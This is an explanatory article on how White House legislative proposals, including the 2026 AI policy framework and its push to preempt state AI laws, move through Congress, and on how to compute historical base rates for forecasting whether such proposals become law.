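# How often White House AI policy proposals become law, and how to forecast it

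## What a White House legislative framework is and how it can become law

A White House legislative framework is a document in which the president's staff recommend laws to Congress. It has no legal force. Only Congress can pass a federal statute, but the president can recommend one. Article II of the Constitution provides that the president shall propose to Congress "such Measures as he shall judge necessary and expedient". Presidents have relied on that clause to ask for laws on health care, immigration, cybersecurity and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The current example is the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. Each separate request in a framework is a component. The most disputed component of the AI framework is preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject.

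A component of a framework becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass the same bill containing it. The president must then sign the bill or let it become law unsigned, or Congress must override a veto.

Presidents did not routinely send Congress a legislative program until the twentieth century. *The President's Legislative Agenda* (Pfiffner 1988) recounts that Congress dominated policymaking in the nineteenth century and that William Howard Taft was the first modern president to send it a draft bill, which seemed a little presumptuous at the time. Franklin Roosevelt's White House drafted nearly all the major bills of his first hundred days. Harry Truman made the annual legislative message routine, and when Dwight Eisenhower neglected to send one, members of Congress complained until he resumed the practice. Congress has expected these requests ever since, though it has no duty to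 grant them.

### What each kind of document commits anyone to

News reports often call several kinds of White House document "the president's plan". For a forecaster, the useful difference between them is who must act after publication.

| Document | Who would have to act | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies | Agencies must comply, as far as the president's own or delegated power reaches |
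| Strategy or action plan | Federal agencies | Priorities only; agencies act under powers they already have |
| Legislative framework | Congress | Nothing; the White House names its aims and leaves the wording open |
| Draft bill text | Congress | Nothing, though the administration now stands behind exact words |
| Budget request | Congress | Nothing; Congress sets the sums |
| State of the Union request | Congress | Nothing; it may be one line in a speech |
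| Statement of Administration Policy | Congress, on one pending bill | Nothing in law; the White House goes on record for or against |

Only the executive order binds anyone. According to *Executive Orders*, a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's Article II powers or on power that Congress has delegated. An administration that wants to go beyond those powers has to ask Congress for a statute, as the AI framework does. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, traces the framework to a December 2025 executive order that called on two presidential advisers to prepare legislative recommendations. The order could not make Congress take them up. CSET describes the framework as a non-binding list of recommendations with no directives for the executive branch, unlike the July 2025 AI Action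 Plan, which dealt mostly with what agencies should do. *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, calls it a congressional "ask" and points to the recurring phrase "Congress should".

Draft bill text is a firmer kind of request because a member of Congress can introduce it unchanged. Before an agency sends Congress a draft of its own, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget and coordination staff, must clear it under a standing instruction called Circular A-19, so that the executive branch takes one position. The annual budget request, due in early February but often late, also tends to come with legislative proposals.

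OMB also issues Statements of Administration Policy, which come much later in a bill's life. The Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2016) explains that OMB usually releases one when a bill reaches the House Rules Committee or the floor of either chamber. OMB can threaten a veto firmly, by writing that the president would veto the bill, or less firmly, by writing that senior advisers would recommend a veto, which leaves the president more room to bargain. Nearly every entry in the White House's running list, *Statements of Administration Policy*, names a numbered bill or resolution. OMB issued three statements on the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, on September 8, September 9 and December 9, 2025, as the act's text moved from one bill number to another.

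### From request to bill to floor vote

The White House needs a member of Congress to introduce its proposal because only members may introduce legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Members occasionally introduce bills at the president's request. Attorneys in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office help turn the policy into statutory language.

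The Speaker then refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions, while a Senate bill nearly always goes to the single committee responsible for its main subject. A House bill that followed a broad framework covering child safety, copyright and electricity prices would probably go to several committees at once, each working on its own part.

Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, but a bill can advance without one. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members debate and vote on changes, then vote on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority. Reported bills go on a calendar, but many never reach the floor.

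Majority party leaders in the House decide which bills reach the floor, and they have two main ways to bring one up. Most bills go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. That is 290 votes if all 435 members vote, more than either party holds, so a bill needs support from both parties to pass this way. For a contested bill, the leaders use the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes a special rule that sets the terms of debate and which amendments members may offer. The House adopts the rule and passes the bill by simple majority, so a united majority party can do both without minority votes.

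### The 60-vote threshold and budget reconciliation

In the Senate, a simple majority cannot cut off debate on most questions, so a group of senators can filibuster a bill, holding it back by refusing to let debate end. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the whole Senate agree, normally 60 senators, debate can run for at most 30 more hours, and the bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. The motion to take up a bill is also open to debate, so supporters may need 60 votes just to begin considering it. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this.

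Neither party is near the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, and will still need Republican votes for most legislation. A majority could abolish the threshold through the "nuclear option", in which 51 senators set a new precedent, but that looks unlikely soon. Schumer, re-elected as the Democrats' Senate leader on December 1, 2026, has refused to commit either way (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, *Newsweek*). President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to drop the rule during 2026, but their leader, John Thune, repeatedly said the votes were not there. Mesa expects no showdown before the 2028 election, since Trump could veto whatever a Democratic majority passed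 without the rule.

Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on spending and taxes, is the main way around the threshold. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to write the changes. The law limits Senate debate on the resulting bill, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it.

The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is incidental to its policy effect, and the provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A plain ban on state AI laws, for instance, does not change federal spending or revenue, so members who want one in a reconciliation bill have to tie it to federal funds. In 2025, some tried to do so by making states' access to certain federal money depend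 on not enforcing their AI laws. Reconciliation is a poor fit for most AI components, which set rules for companies or for states.

### The second chamber and the two-year clock

After one chamber passes a bill, the other has to pass the same text. Usually it agrees to the version it received. When it does not, the chambers can send amended versions back and forth, or appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise, which each chamber must accept or reject whole. The chambers can easily drop a component that one wants and the other dislikes while keeping the rest of the bill.

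A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress opened in January 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not enacted by then expires, even if one chamber has passed it, and a sponsor who wants to continue must introduce a new bill in the next Congress and go through committee again. The lame-duck session, between the November election and January 3, is the last chance to pass unfinished bills. A framework does not expire with the Congress because it is not a bill. The White House can keep citing it afterward, but it still has no legal force.

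### Must-pass bills as vehicles

Few proposals have to pass as standalone bills. A provision can be added to a larger bill that Congress is nearly certain to pass, which is called its vehicle. Annual spending bills are common vehicles because agencies shut down without them. Another is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending each year. Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years by fiscal 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act gives that regularity as part of the reason other committees' bills so often end up in it. The label "must-pass" fits the NDAA a little loosely because the act provides no money, though many of the authorities in it expire when the fiscal year ends.

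The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 shows how a legislative vehicle, a bill that can carry other proposals, moves through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) traces the act through three bill numbers. The House passed H.R. 3838 by 231 to 196 on September 10, 2025, and the Senate passed S. 2296 by 77 to 20 on October 9. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a joint text without a conference committee and released it on December 8 as an amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill. The House agreed to it on December 10 and the Senate on December 17, and the president signed it on December 18, ten days after the text was released.

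The U.S. Government Publishing Office's catalog entry, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, lists more than a dozen other named acts inside the statute, including the International Nuclear Energy Act and the Lumbee Fairness Act, which concerns federal recognition of a Native American tribe in North Carolina. The White House's signing notice, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025), mentions commerce and judiciary programs alongside the military ones.

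The Defense Department periodically sends Congress packages of legislative proposals for this bill, and the version first introduced typically contains only what the administration requested. The committees then rewrite the text, and in the Senate the committee often acts on a version other than the president's.

Adding an unrelated provision to the NDAA also requires permission. According to the companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, a member of the House Armed Services Committee whose amendment touches another committee's subject must usually bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. An AI provision would commonly need such a letter from a chair outside the defense committees.

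*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the next NDAA that the full House had passed with the one that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by mid-October 2026.

### Where the president decides and where the president can only persuade

The president's formal power over a bill begins when both chambers have passed identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unsigned, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain one. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually accommodates the president's position before passing a bill.

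A president can veto nearly any bill but cannot make Congress pass one. Because the president must accept or reject a bill whole, Congress can attach provisions the president opposes to a bill the president wants. Pfiffner gives an example from 1977, when Jimmy Carter tried to cut a set of water projects from the budget and the Senate attached them to an economic stimulus bill that the administration wanted.

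At every earlier step, the president has only influence. White House staff can look for a sponsor, agencies can testify at hearings, OMB can issue its statements, and the congressional liaison office, first established by Eisenhower, can lobby individual members. Favors help less than outsiders tend to assume. Pfiffner judges that making appointments at members' request earns a president little credit, while refusing causes much grief.

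A framework with no sponsor and no bill text has not reached the first of these steps. The House has nothing to refer to a committee, no chair can schedule a markup, and OMB has no bill to take a position on. Writing the text also means settling questions that the framework leaves open. In its AI framework, the White House urges that states not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and CSET asks whether that covers automated decisions in hiring and health care. Whoever drafts the bill will have to answer, and either answer could lose votes that the general phrase had kept.

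## Deciding what counts as a proposal and what counts as enactment

Before calculating a base rate for White House proposals, a forecaster has to settle four questions, each of which can change the result by a large factor.

- The unit is what goes into the count, either a whole framework or each component of one.
- The threshold is how much of the unit Congress must enact: all of it, part of it, or anything at all.
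- The time window is how long Congress has: one year, the rest of the same Congress, or the rest of the same presidency.
- Attribution is the link between proposal and law. Under a strict rule the law must derive from the proposal, and under a loose rule it only has to match it.

Excluding partial enactments can nearly halve the measured success rate. In *Donning the Hat of Chief Legislator*, Hoffman and Howard (2004) found a median success rate for State of the Union requests of 43.3 percent with partial enactments included and 23.6 percent without them.

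### One plan under several rules

President Biden's American Jobs Plan illustrates all four choices. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), dated March 31, called on Congress to spend about $2 trillion over eight years on roads, water pipes, home care, factories and other things. It also asked for the PRO Act, a union-organizing law, and for higher corporate taxes. Congress responded with the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Senate passed it 69 to 30 on August 10, the House passed it 228 to 206 on November 5, and Biden signed it on November 15.

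The table compares the plan's main components with the new money in the Act. The first thirteen rows use figures from the Progressive Caucus Action Fund's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act* (2021). This is an advocacy group's comparison of the plan with the Senate's text, which the House later passed unchanged. The next four rows use the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *What's In the Bipartisan Infrastructure Plan?*. "Fully" means at least 90 percent of the amount requested.

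| Component | Plan ($ billion) | Act ($ billion) | Enacted by November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, bridges and major projects | 154 | 110 | Partly |
| Power grid | 79 | 73 | Fully |
| Passenger and freight rail | 74 | 66 | Partly |
| Broadband | 100 | 65 | Partly |
| Drinking water and wastewater | 111 | 57 | Partly |
| Resilience to disasters | 49 | 51 | Fully |
| Public transit | 77 | 39 | Partly |
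| Airports | 25 | 25 | Fully |
| Environmental cleanup | 21 | 21 | Fully |
| Ports and waterways | 17 | 17 | Fully |
| Electric vehicles | 178 | 15 | Partly |
| Road safety | 19 | 11 | Partly |
| Reconnecting divided communities | 24 | 1 | Partly |
| Home and community-based care | 400 | None | No |
| Tax credits, mostly for clean energy | 424 | None | No |
| Housing, schools and public buildings | 326 | None | No |
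| Research, manufacturing and other | 566 | None | No |
| PRO Act | No sum | None | No |
| Corporate tax increases | Raises money | None | No |

The plan failed if success requires enacting all of it, but succeeded if enacting any part is enough. Counted by component, it partly succeeded, with Congress enacting 13 of 19 components (68 percent) at least in part, including 5 (26 percent) in full. The Act provided about $550 billion of the proposed $2.6 trillion, or 21 percent.

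The 68 percent depends on how finely the table divides the plan. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *What's in President Biden's American Jobs Plan?* breaks the same proposal into 45 spending lines. Only about 15 of them, or one-third, match money in the Act, because the plan made a few large requests for infrastructure and many, mostly small, requests for research, training and housing. A forecaster should settle the list of components from the proposal's own headings before looking at what passed.

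The share of proposed dollars enacted also depends on the denominator. The Act provided 59 percent of the plan's proposed funding in the thirteen areas they share, but only 13 percent of the $4.4 trillion that Biden proposed in the plan and the companion American Families Plan together. News reports often gave the Act's size as $1.2 trillion, which includes the continuation of existing programs. The plan's figures covered only additional spending, so dividing $1.2 trillion by them would more than double the success rate.

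The score also depends on the thresholds for "fully" and "partly". Rail misses "fully" by one percentage point. Electric vehicles count as "partly" with 8 percent of the request. If a component had to receive at least half its request to count, the score would drop from 13 to 11. The comparison also depends on the time period, because the plan covered eight years and the Act five. Measured per year, the Act spends $110 billion in the shared areas, compared with the plan's $116 billion, and nine components pass the 90 percent mark instead of five. Sources also give different figures for the roads and bridges request. The fact sheet lists $115 billion, which would make the Act's $110 billion close to full enactment, but *Here's what is in the bipartisan infrastructure package* (Lobosco and Luhby, 2021) puts Biden's request at $159 billion.

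Two careful coders could also disagree about the rows marked "No". The Act reinstated Superfund fees on chemicals, which pay for cleaning up toxic sites, and the tax part of the plan had included a similar proposal. The Act also funded demonstration projects for hydrogen and advanced nuclear power, which the plan had listed under research, and home weatherization, listed under housing. Counting any trace of a request as enactment would raise the total from 13 to 16.

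### Time and attribution

A one-year window ends on March 31, 2022, and includes only one major result, the Infrastructure Act. Extending it to the end of the same Congress, in January 2023, adds two laws from August 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for semiconductors, close to the $50 billion the plan had proposed. The Inflation Reduction Act contained clean-energy tax credits, a 15 percent minimum tax on the reported profits of very large corporations, and a $27 billion fund much like the clean-energy investment "accelerator" that the plan had proposed, also at $27 billion.

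With those laws included, Congress had enacted at least part of 17 of the 19 components. Most people would call this a success, though the count is generous. The $326 billion row for housing, schools and buildings counts as enacted mainly because of much smaller energy programs, such as the $27 billion fund. Fortune (2022) noted that affordable housing money and support for older and disabled people had dropped out of the Inflation Reduction Act. Home care and the PRO Act were not enacted within any of the time windows, including the one that runs to the end of Biden's presidency.

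*Communicating as Chief Legislator* (Hoffman and Howard, 2005) counts only what Congress enacted in the session after each State of the Union address, because presidents give a new address every year and can repeat requests that still matter to them. But this method counts a repeated request as a failure every year until Congress grants it. Every president from Reagan to Clinton asked at least twice for the line-item veto, the power to cancel single items in a spending bill, before Congress granted it in a law the Supreme Court later struck down. A White House may publish a policy framework only once, so the rest of that Congress is a fairer minimum window for a framework. A second count through the end of the presidency would include proposals that took longer to pass.

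Attribution is the hardest of the four to judge. Some evidence ties the Infrastructure Act to the plan. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) of July 28 on the Senate deal describes a Grid Deployment Authority, a Safe Streets for All program and a program to reconnect neighborhoods split by highways, all of which appeared in the March document, in places word for word. But the White House wrote both documents and had reason to present the deal as its own. The Progressive Caucus Action Fund found that the Act's policy provisions largely came from four bills that Senate committees had already passed. Surface transportation programs were due to expire on September 30, 2021, so Congress would have had to pass a highway bill even without Biden's plan.

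The semiconductor money is even harder to classify. The plan asked for it "as called for in the bipartisan CHIPS Act", so the president was endorsing an idea that members of Congress already had. Hoffman and Howard warn that some State of the Union requests are like this, with the president taking a position on a bill already headed for passage.

The loose rule works better for forecasting. Someone who asks whether Congress will override state AI laws usually cares whether it happens, not who thought of it first. Two raters can also compare a statute with a request far more reliably than they can reconstruct who persuaded whom. But a match is only weak evidence of the president's influence, so the resulting base rate partly measures how often a White House asks for things that Congress was going to do anyway.

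### Which documents enter the case lists

Counting also requires a rule for what qualifies as a proposal. *Congressional Quarterly* used to publish a "box score" of the share of presidential proposals that Congress approved. It dropped the measure in 1975, after critics objected that deciding what counted as a presidential request was too subjective (Linde 2012, *Presidential Success in a Bicameral Legislature*).

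The case lists include a document if the White House published it and it addresses Congress, makes several substantive requests, and is not a budget.

The first part excludes campaign platforms and drafts that agencies send to committees on their own. The second excludes executive orders and plans for agencies, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025. "Several" means at least three, and "substantive" means that the document describes what the law should do, which excludes the one-line requests common in speeches. The definition also excludes budgets, because they contain hundreds of requests and Congress has to pass spending bills every year whatever the president proposes. The American Jobs Plan qualifies through its March 2021 fact sheet. The White House also included the plan in its next budget at $2.6 trillion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Breaking Down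 the Proposals in the President's FY 2022 Budget*, but this does not count as a second case.

### Two ways to draw a bad sample

Listing proposals from memory can easily produce a wrong base rate. Hoffman and Howard observe that Clinton will always be noted for failing to reform health care and Reagan remembered for the 1981 tax cut. People remember fights like these but forget frameworks that no member of Congress turned into a bill and modest requests that passed inside a long defense act. Omitting the failed frameworks makes the estimate too high, omitting the enacted requests makes it too low, and nobody can tell from memory which error is larger. The remedy is to build the list from publication records, such as archived White House websites, and to look up the outcomes only after the list is final.

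Counting only proposals that reached a vote overstates how often proposals become law. If a White House makes 100 proposals, of which 30 reach a final vote and 24 become law, the success rate is 80 percent of those voted on but 24 percent of all proposals. Real figures can differ in this way because House leaders rarely hold a vote they expect to lose, so most failures happen earlier and leave no roll call.

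Many studies of presidential success use roll calls, which can count a bill as a win even if it never becomes law. Linde gives the example of the HOPE Act, a stem cell research bill that President George W. Bush favored. The Senate passed it in 2007, which the usual method counts as a win for Bush, but the bill never got out of committee in the House. Linde instead checked bills from 1969 to 2010 against a database of public laws to see whether they were enacted. However, Linde included only bills that had received a final passage vote, so the resulting rates are too high to apply to a framework that has just been released.

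### Writing a question that two judges would answer the same way

The same four choices have to appear in the wording of any forecast question, along with a source that settles it. "Will Congress pass the White House AI framework?" leaves all of them open. A usable version for the preemption component might read:

> **Will a federal law preempt state AI laws by January 20, 2029?** Yes, if a bill becomes public law after December 5, 2026 and before noon Eastern time on January 20, 2029, and its text bars states from enforcing their own AI laws in at least two of these four subjects: AI model safety, automated decisions about people (such as hiring or lending), chatbot conduct, and labeling of AI-generated content. The ban must last at least one year. It may have exceptions if it still covers laws in two of the subjects. Conditions on federal grants, statements of Congress's opinion, agency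 rules, executive orders and court rulings do not count. The law need not mention the White House framework. The National Archives' list of public laws determines whether and when the bill became law, and the statute's text determines the rest. Later repeal or a court injunction does not change the answer.

The deadline for enactment is the end of the presidential term because a president can sign a bill in the days after the Congress that passed it has ended. The National Archives' list of public laws is better evidence of enactment than news reports, which often use "passed" for a vote in one chamber. For the Infrastructure Act, the Archives' *Supplemental List of Public Laws* (2021) gives the bill number (H.R. 3684), the law number (117-58), and the date (November 15, 2021).

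Whoever writes such a question should test it on hypothetical laws before anyone forecasts on it. A three-year ban on enforcing any state AI law, passed as part of a defense act, would resolve Yes. A national labeling standard that overrides only state labeling laws would resolve No, because it covers one subject. A law that withholds broadband money from states with AI laws would also resolve No. Members of Congress tried roughly that in 2025, so a forecaster who cares about it should write a second question.

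Suppose Congress overrides state AI laws only "to the extent of a conflict" with a new federal standard. One judge could call that a ban on enforcement, while another could say that most state laws survive. To settle this, the question needs another sentence: "A clause that overrides only state laws in conflict with federal requirements does not count."

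## How often presidents' requests to Congress have succeeded

Congress has enacted about a quarter of presidents' State of the Union requests in full and a little over a third at least in part. A sample of formal proposals since 1949 shows a similar result. Other published rates range from under 2 percent to 93 percent, mostly because their compilers counted different things, so a forecaster needs to know each rate's denominator.

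### State of the Union requests since 1965

The most current count, by the political scientists Hoffman and Howard, covers addresses through 2024. It includes the speeches new presidents give to a joint session soon after taking office, according to a 2024 ABC analysis on Good Morning America's site. A request is a full success only if Congress enacted all of it within a year, according to an article on the project quoted in The Daily Parker's blog post *More follow-up from Tuesday* (2018). It is a partial success if Congress enacted some of it.

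Their latest totals, in Dominican University of California's *ABC News Cites Professor Howard’s State of Union Studies*, cover 1,871 presidential requests. Congress enacted 23.9 percent in full and 13.3 percent in part, and the other 62.7 percent failed.

The combined rate has fallen slightly, to 37.2 percent. The public broadcaster GBH reported it as 39.4 percent in 2016, and the 2018 figures were about 25 percent for full success and 14 percent for partial success. Because the rate includes half a century of older requests, it takes a run of poor years to lower it by two points. The university's yearly figures for Donald Trump and Joe Biden show such a run. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

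| Address | Requests | Enacted in full | Enacted in part | At least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump 2017 | 23 | 1 | 4 | 22% |
| Trump 2018 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 29% |
| Trump 2019 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| Trump 2020 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Biden 2021 | 43 | 3 | 6 | 21% |
| Biden 2023 | 47 | 7 | 1 | 17% |
| Biden 2024 | 37 | 7 | 2 | 24% |
| All seven | 206 | 28 | 16 | 21% |

The university's summary omits Biden's 2022 address. The CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act both became law that August, so including the address would probably raise his success rate, though not by much. If Biden had made 40 requests in 2022 and Congress had enacted half of them at least in part, his four-year rate would be 28 percent.

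Among presidents from 1965 to 2014, Gerald Ford had the lowest success rate, 28 percent, according to Hoffman and Howard's figures as reported by The Washington Times (2015). Barack Obama had the next lowest, with 64 successes in 209 requests from 2009 to 2014, or 31 percent. Bill Clinton's rate was 44 percent. Trump's first-term rate was lower than Ford's, with 18 successes in 79 requests, or 23 percent.

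Biden's 2021 success rate also depends heavily on which document is used to count his requests. Congress enacted at least part of 13 of the American Jobs Plan's 19 components that year, but only 9 of the 43 requests in his address to Congress. The plan consisted largely of infrastructure proposals, on which a deal was possible, while the speech covered his wider agenda.

### What moves the yearly rate

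Success rates vary widely from year to year. Congress passed 33 of the 57 proposals in Clinton's 1997 address and 25 of the 45 in Obama's 2010 address, at least in part. It passed 2 of Obama's 41 in 2013 and 1 of Reagan's 19 in 1987. Party control explains some of this variation. ABC News' *What to expect from Trump's address to Congress* (2025) puts the success rate at about 2 in 5 when the president's party holds both chambers and 1 in 3 when it does not.

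Hoffman and Howard prefer the median of the yearly rates to a president's pooled record because presidents repeat requests. The choice can shift the result by several points. Excluding 2013 and 2014 reduces Obama's 64 successes to 57 of 139 requests for his first term, or 41 percent. *History against Obama's State of the Union proposals* (2015) gives about 45 percent for the same four years and a median yearly rate of 43 percent for all presidents. The gap between 41 and 45 percent probably arises because the first figure pools the requests and the second averages the years.

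Some requests succeed without a new law. In 2015 Obama had eight full successes, but five of them were requests that Congress refrain from something, such as repealing the Affordable Care Act or imposing new sanctions on Iran. In 1996 Clinton asked Congress never to shut down the government again. Requests of this kind are easy to grant under divided government, when neither side can pass much. Excluding them would better measure how often presidents get new statutes, and would lower the success rate below 37 percent.

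The count also gives every request the same weight, so Clinton's plea about shutdowns counts as much as his request for national health care reform, a contrast GBH draws. A small number of requests can make a year's rate nearly meaningless. None of Obama's five requests in 2016 or Trump's 12 in 2020 became law, but Congress enacted at least part of 9 of Biden's 37 in 2024. All three were presidential election years. The next figures may also rest on few requests, because Trump's address in February 2026 made few to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump-led GOP lacks clear midterm legislative agenda after State of the Union* (2026).

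### Counts of all formal proposals

A typical address contains 33 or 34 requests, but presidents make many more over a year in special messages, letters and draft bills. Several scholars have tried to count all of a president's requests.

*Congressional Quarterly* made the best-known attempt with its boxscore, which ran from 1953 to 1975. For the Kennedy and Johnson years the magazine's figures were:

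- 48 percent in 1961, 45 percent in 1962 and 27 percent in 1963, under John F. Kennedy
- just over 57 percent in 1964 and nearly 69 percent in 1965, under Lyndon Johnson

*The First Year* (Stathis, 2001), a Congressional Research Service report on new presidents' dealings with Congress, gives these numbers in a footnote. They are far above the recent State of the Union rates, even though Biden's party held both chambers in 2021, as Kennedy's did throughout his presidency.

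The weak point in these success rates was always the number of proposals counted. In 1954 *Congressional Quarterly* counted 214 proposals from Dwight Eisenhower, partly because it listed each point of the farm program separately. Grouping related proposals as Congress would in bills reduced the count to 65. The success rate also depends on the date of the count. On July 1, 1953, Congress had finished work on 11 of Eisenhower's 37 proposals, or 30 percent. When the session ended about five weeks later, it had finished work on 32 of 44, or 73 percent.

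White House staff knew that a president's success rate depended on which requests were counted. Rudalevige (2002), in *Managing the President's Program*, cites a 1962 memo in which Kennedy's aide Ted Sorensen suggested adding bills expected to pass in order to "fatten our 'batting average.'" A Nixon aide who had to compare Nixon's record with Kennedy's worried about "comparing apples and avocados".

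Later scholars built their own lists, mostly from the *Public Papers of the Presidents*, the official published record of what presidents say and write. Rudalevige found 6,926 specific legislative proposals in 2,796 messages to Congress between 1949 and 1996, or about 144 proposals a year. They range from Harry Truman's call in January 1949 for stronger antitrust laws to Clinton's request in September 1996 for more money for a NASA education program. In *Legislating Together* (1993), Peterson counted 5,069 proposals from Eisenhower through 1984, about 158 a year. Peterson's yearly count is higher even though it covers only domestic policy, so the two must have split proposals differently. On either count, the State of the Union address contains roughly a quarter of a president's requests in a year, presumably the most prominent ones.

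Both scholars were mainly trying to explain success. Peterson sampled 299 proposals and argued that people who picture the president as the center of government underestimate how often Congress cooperates with presidents. Rudalevige traced who had drafted each of nearly 400 proposals and found that those written by the White House did worse in Congress than those from the departments, even after allowing for party strength and the president's popularity. The download page *Other data* hosts his list and an extension to 2004, which a forecaster could use to pull out proposals on a single subject.

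### The best sample of formal proposals

The most useful rate comes from Villalobos, Vaughn and Azari's *Politics or Policy* (2012), which extended Rudalevige's data to 2010. They mainly studied whether the way presidents talk about a proposal affects its chances, but they also reported how the proposals fared. They drew 496 proposals at random from presidential messages, 16 for each two-year Congress from 1949 to 2010, and graded each by how much of it the president eventually signed into law.

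| Outcome | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat or no action | 278 | 56.0% |
| Less than half enacted | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than half enacted | 66 | 13.3% |
| Substantially all enacted | 115 | 23.2% |

Of the proposals, 44 percent became law at least in part, and 36 percent had more than half of their content become law. For a sample of this size, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way.

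The 23.2 percent for substantially complete enactment is almost the same as Hoffman and Howard's 23.9 percent. This is reassuring, but the two studies are not independent, because the list of proposals drew partly on State of the Union messages and some requests appear in both. "Substantially all" is also a looser standard than complete enactment.

The rates for partial enactment are further apart, at 44 percent against 37, partly because the sample stops in 2010, before the worst years in the State of the Union record. Hoffman and Howard's figure was 39.4 percent before it included the Trump and Biden addresses. The rest of the gap may come from the grading, which counts any score above zero, and from the sampling, which gives every Congress equal weight regardless of how many proposals it received.

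Success rates also depend on what presidents choose to ask for. Cohen, in *The President's Legislative Policy Agenda, 1789–2002*, argues that presidents anticipate how Congress will react and adjust their agendas to match. If so, all of these rates cover only requests that the White House already thought worth making. A president who asks only for measures already advancing in Congress should expect a higher rate than one who asks for measures unlikely to pass, and neither the boxscore nor its successors can be used to tell the two apart.

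### Why vote-based scores are so much higher

*Congressional Quarterly* also produced the presidential support score, which is the share of roll calls that went the president's way, counting only those on which the president had a clear position. This score is usually much higher than the share of requests that Congress enacts, and the two are easy to confuse because reporters and scholars call both a "success rate".

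Stathis's report shows how this happens. Its summary lists first-year results for nine presidents. Eisenhower got two-thirds of his proposals enacted and Kennedy slightly more than half. Johnson got 88 percent in 1964 and 93 percent in 1965, Richard Nixon 74 percent, Jimmy Carter just over 75, Reagan just over 82, George H. W. Bush 63 and Clinton just over 86. The list gives the impression that Congress became far more willing to pass presidents' proposals after Kennedy.

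The measure changes partway down. The figures for Eisenhower and Kennedy are shares of requests. According to the body of the report, those for Johnson, Nixon, Carter and Bush are shares of roll calls. Reagan's 82 percent and Clinton's 86 percent are almost certainly shares of roll calls too, since Reagan's support score in 1981 was about 80 percent and both numbers fit the same series.

For four of the years, Stathis gives enough to compare the two measures directly.

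| Year | President | Roll calls won | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Eisenhower | 89% | 73% (32 of 44) |
| 1961 | Kennedy | 81% | 48% |
| 1964 | Johnson | 88% | 57% |
| 1965 | Johnson | 93% | 69% |

The gap ranges from 16 to 33 percentage points. On votes alone, Eisenhower in 1953 did slightly better than Johnson in 1964, and Kennedy did better than Nixon, Carter or Bush. Kennedy's success rate on requests also depends on which requests are counted. A historian whom Stathis cites found that Congress approved 33 of Kennedy's 53 major recommendations in 1961, or 62 percent, while *Congressional Quarterly*'s fuller list gives 48 percent.

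Most of the gap comes from requests that failed without a roll call vote, which the support score leaves out. The score also includes votes on bills that the president did not propose, and a president can wait to see how a vote is likely to go before taking a position.

Nixon won 74 percent of the votes on which he took a clear stand in 1969, but many of his own proposals did not reach Congress until the summer, and the session ended with the fewest laws in 36 years. In 1989, by contrast, George H. W. Bush won 63 percent, the lowest first-year score of any elected postwar president up to then. *Congressional Quarterly* attributed this partly to how little Bush had asked for.

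Support scores are still useful for comparing years on the same terms. Roll Call's *Data suggests Biden or Trump may struggle with Congress in second term* (2024) found in its own data that recent second-term presidents were 30 percent less successful with the House. But an 80 percent support score does not mean a new proposal has an 80 percent chance of becoming law, and a forecaster who uses the score as a starting estimate will be off by a factor of two or more.

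### The rate for all bills

The share of all bills that become law is at the other extreme. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), House members introduced more than 10,000 bills and senators more than 5,000. Congress enacted 274 public laws, so fewer than 2 percent of the bills became law.

The current Congress is doing no better. It had enacted 121 laws by mid-October 2026, the second-lowest total at that point of any Congress in four decades, according to *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026). Only the 118th had enacted fewer, with 106. The 118th finished with 274, passing more than half of its laws in the last few months, so the current total may also rise a good deal before January. These totals include ceremonial laws, such as those that rename federal buildings, so the number of laws that change policy is lower still.

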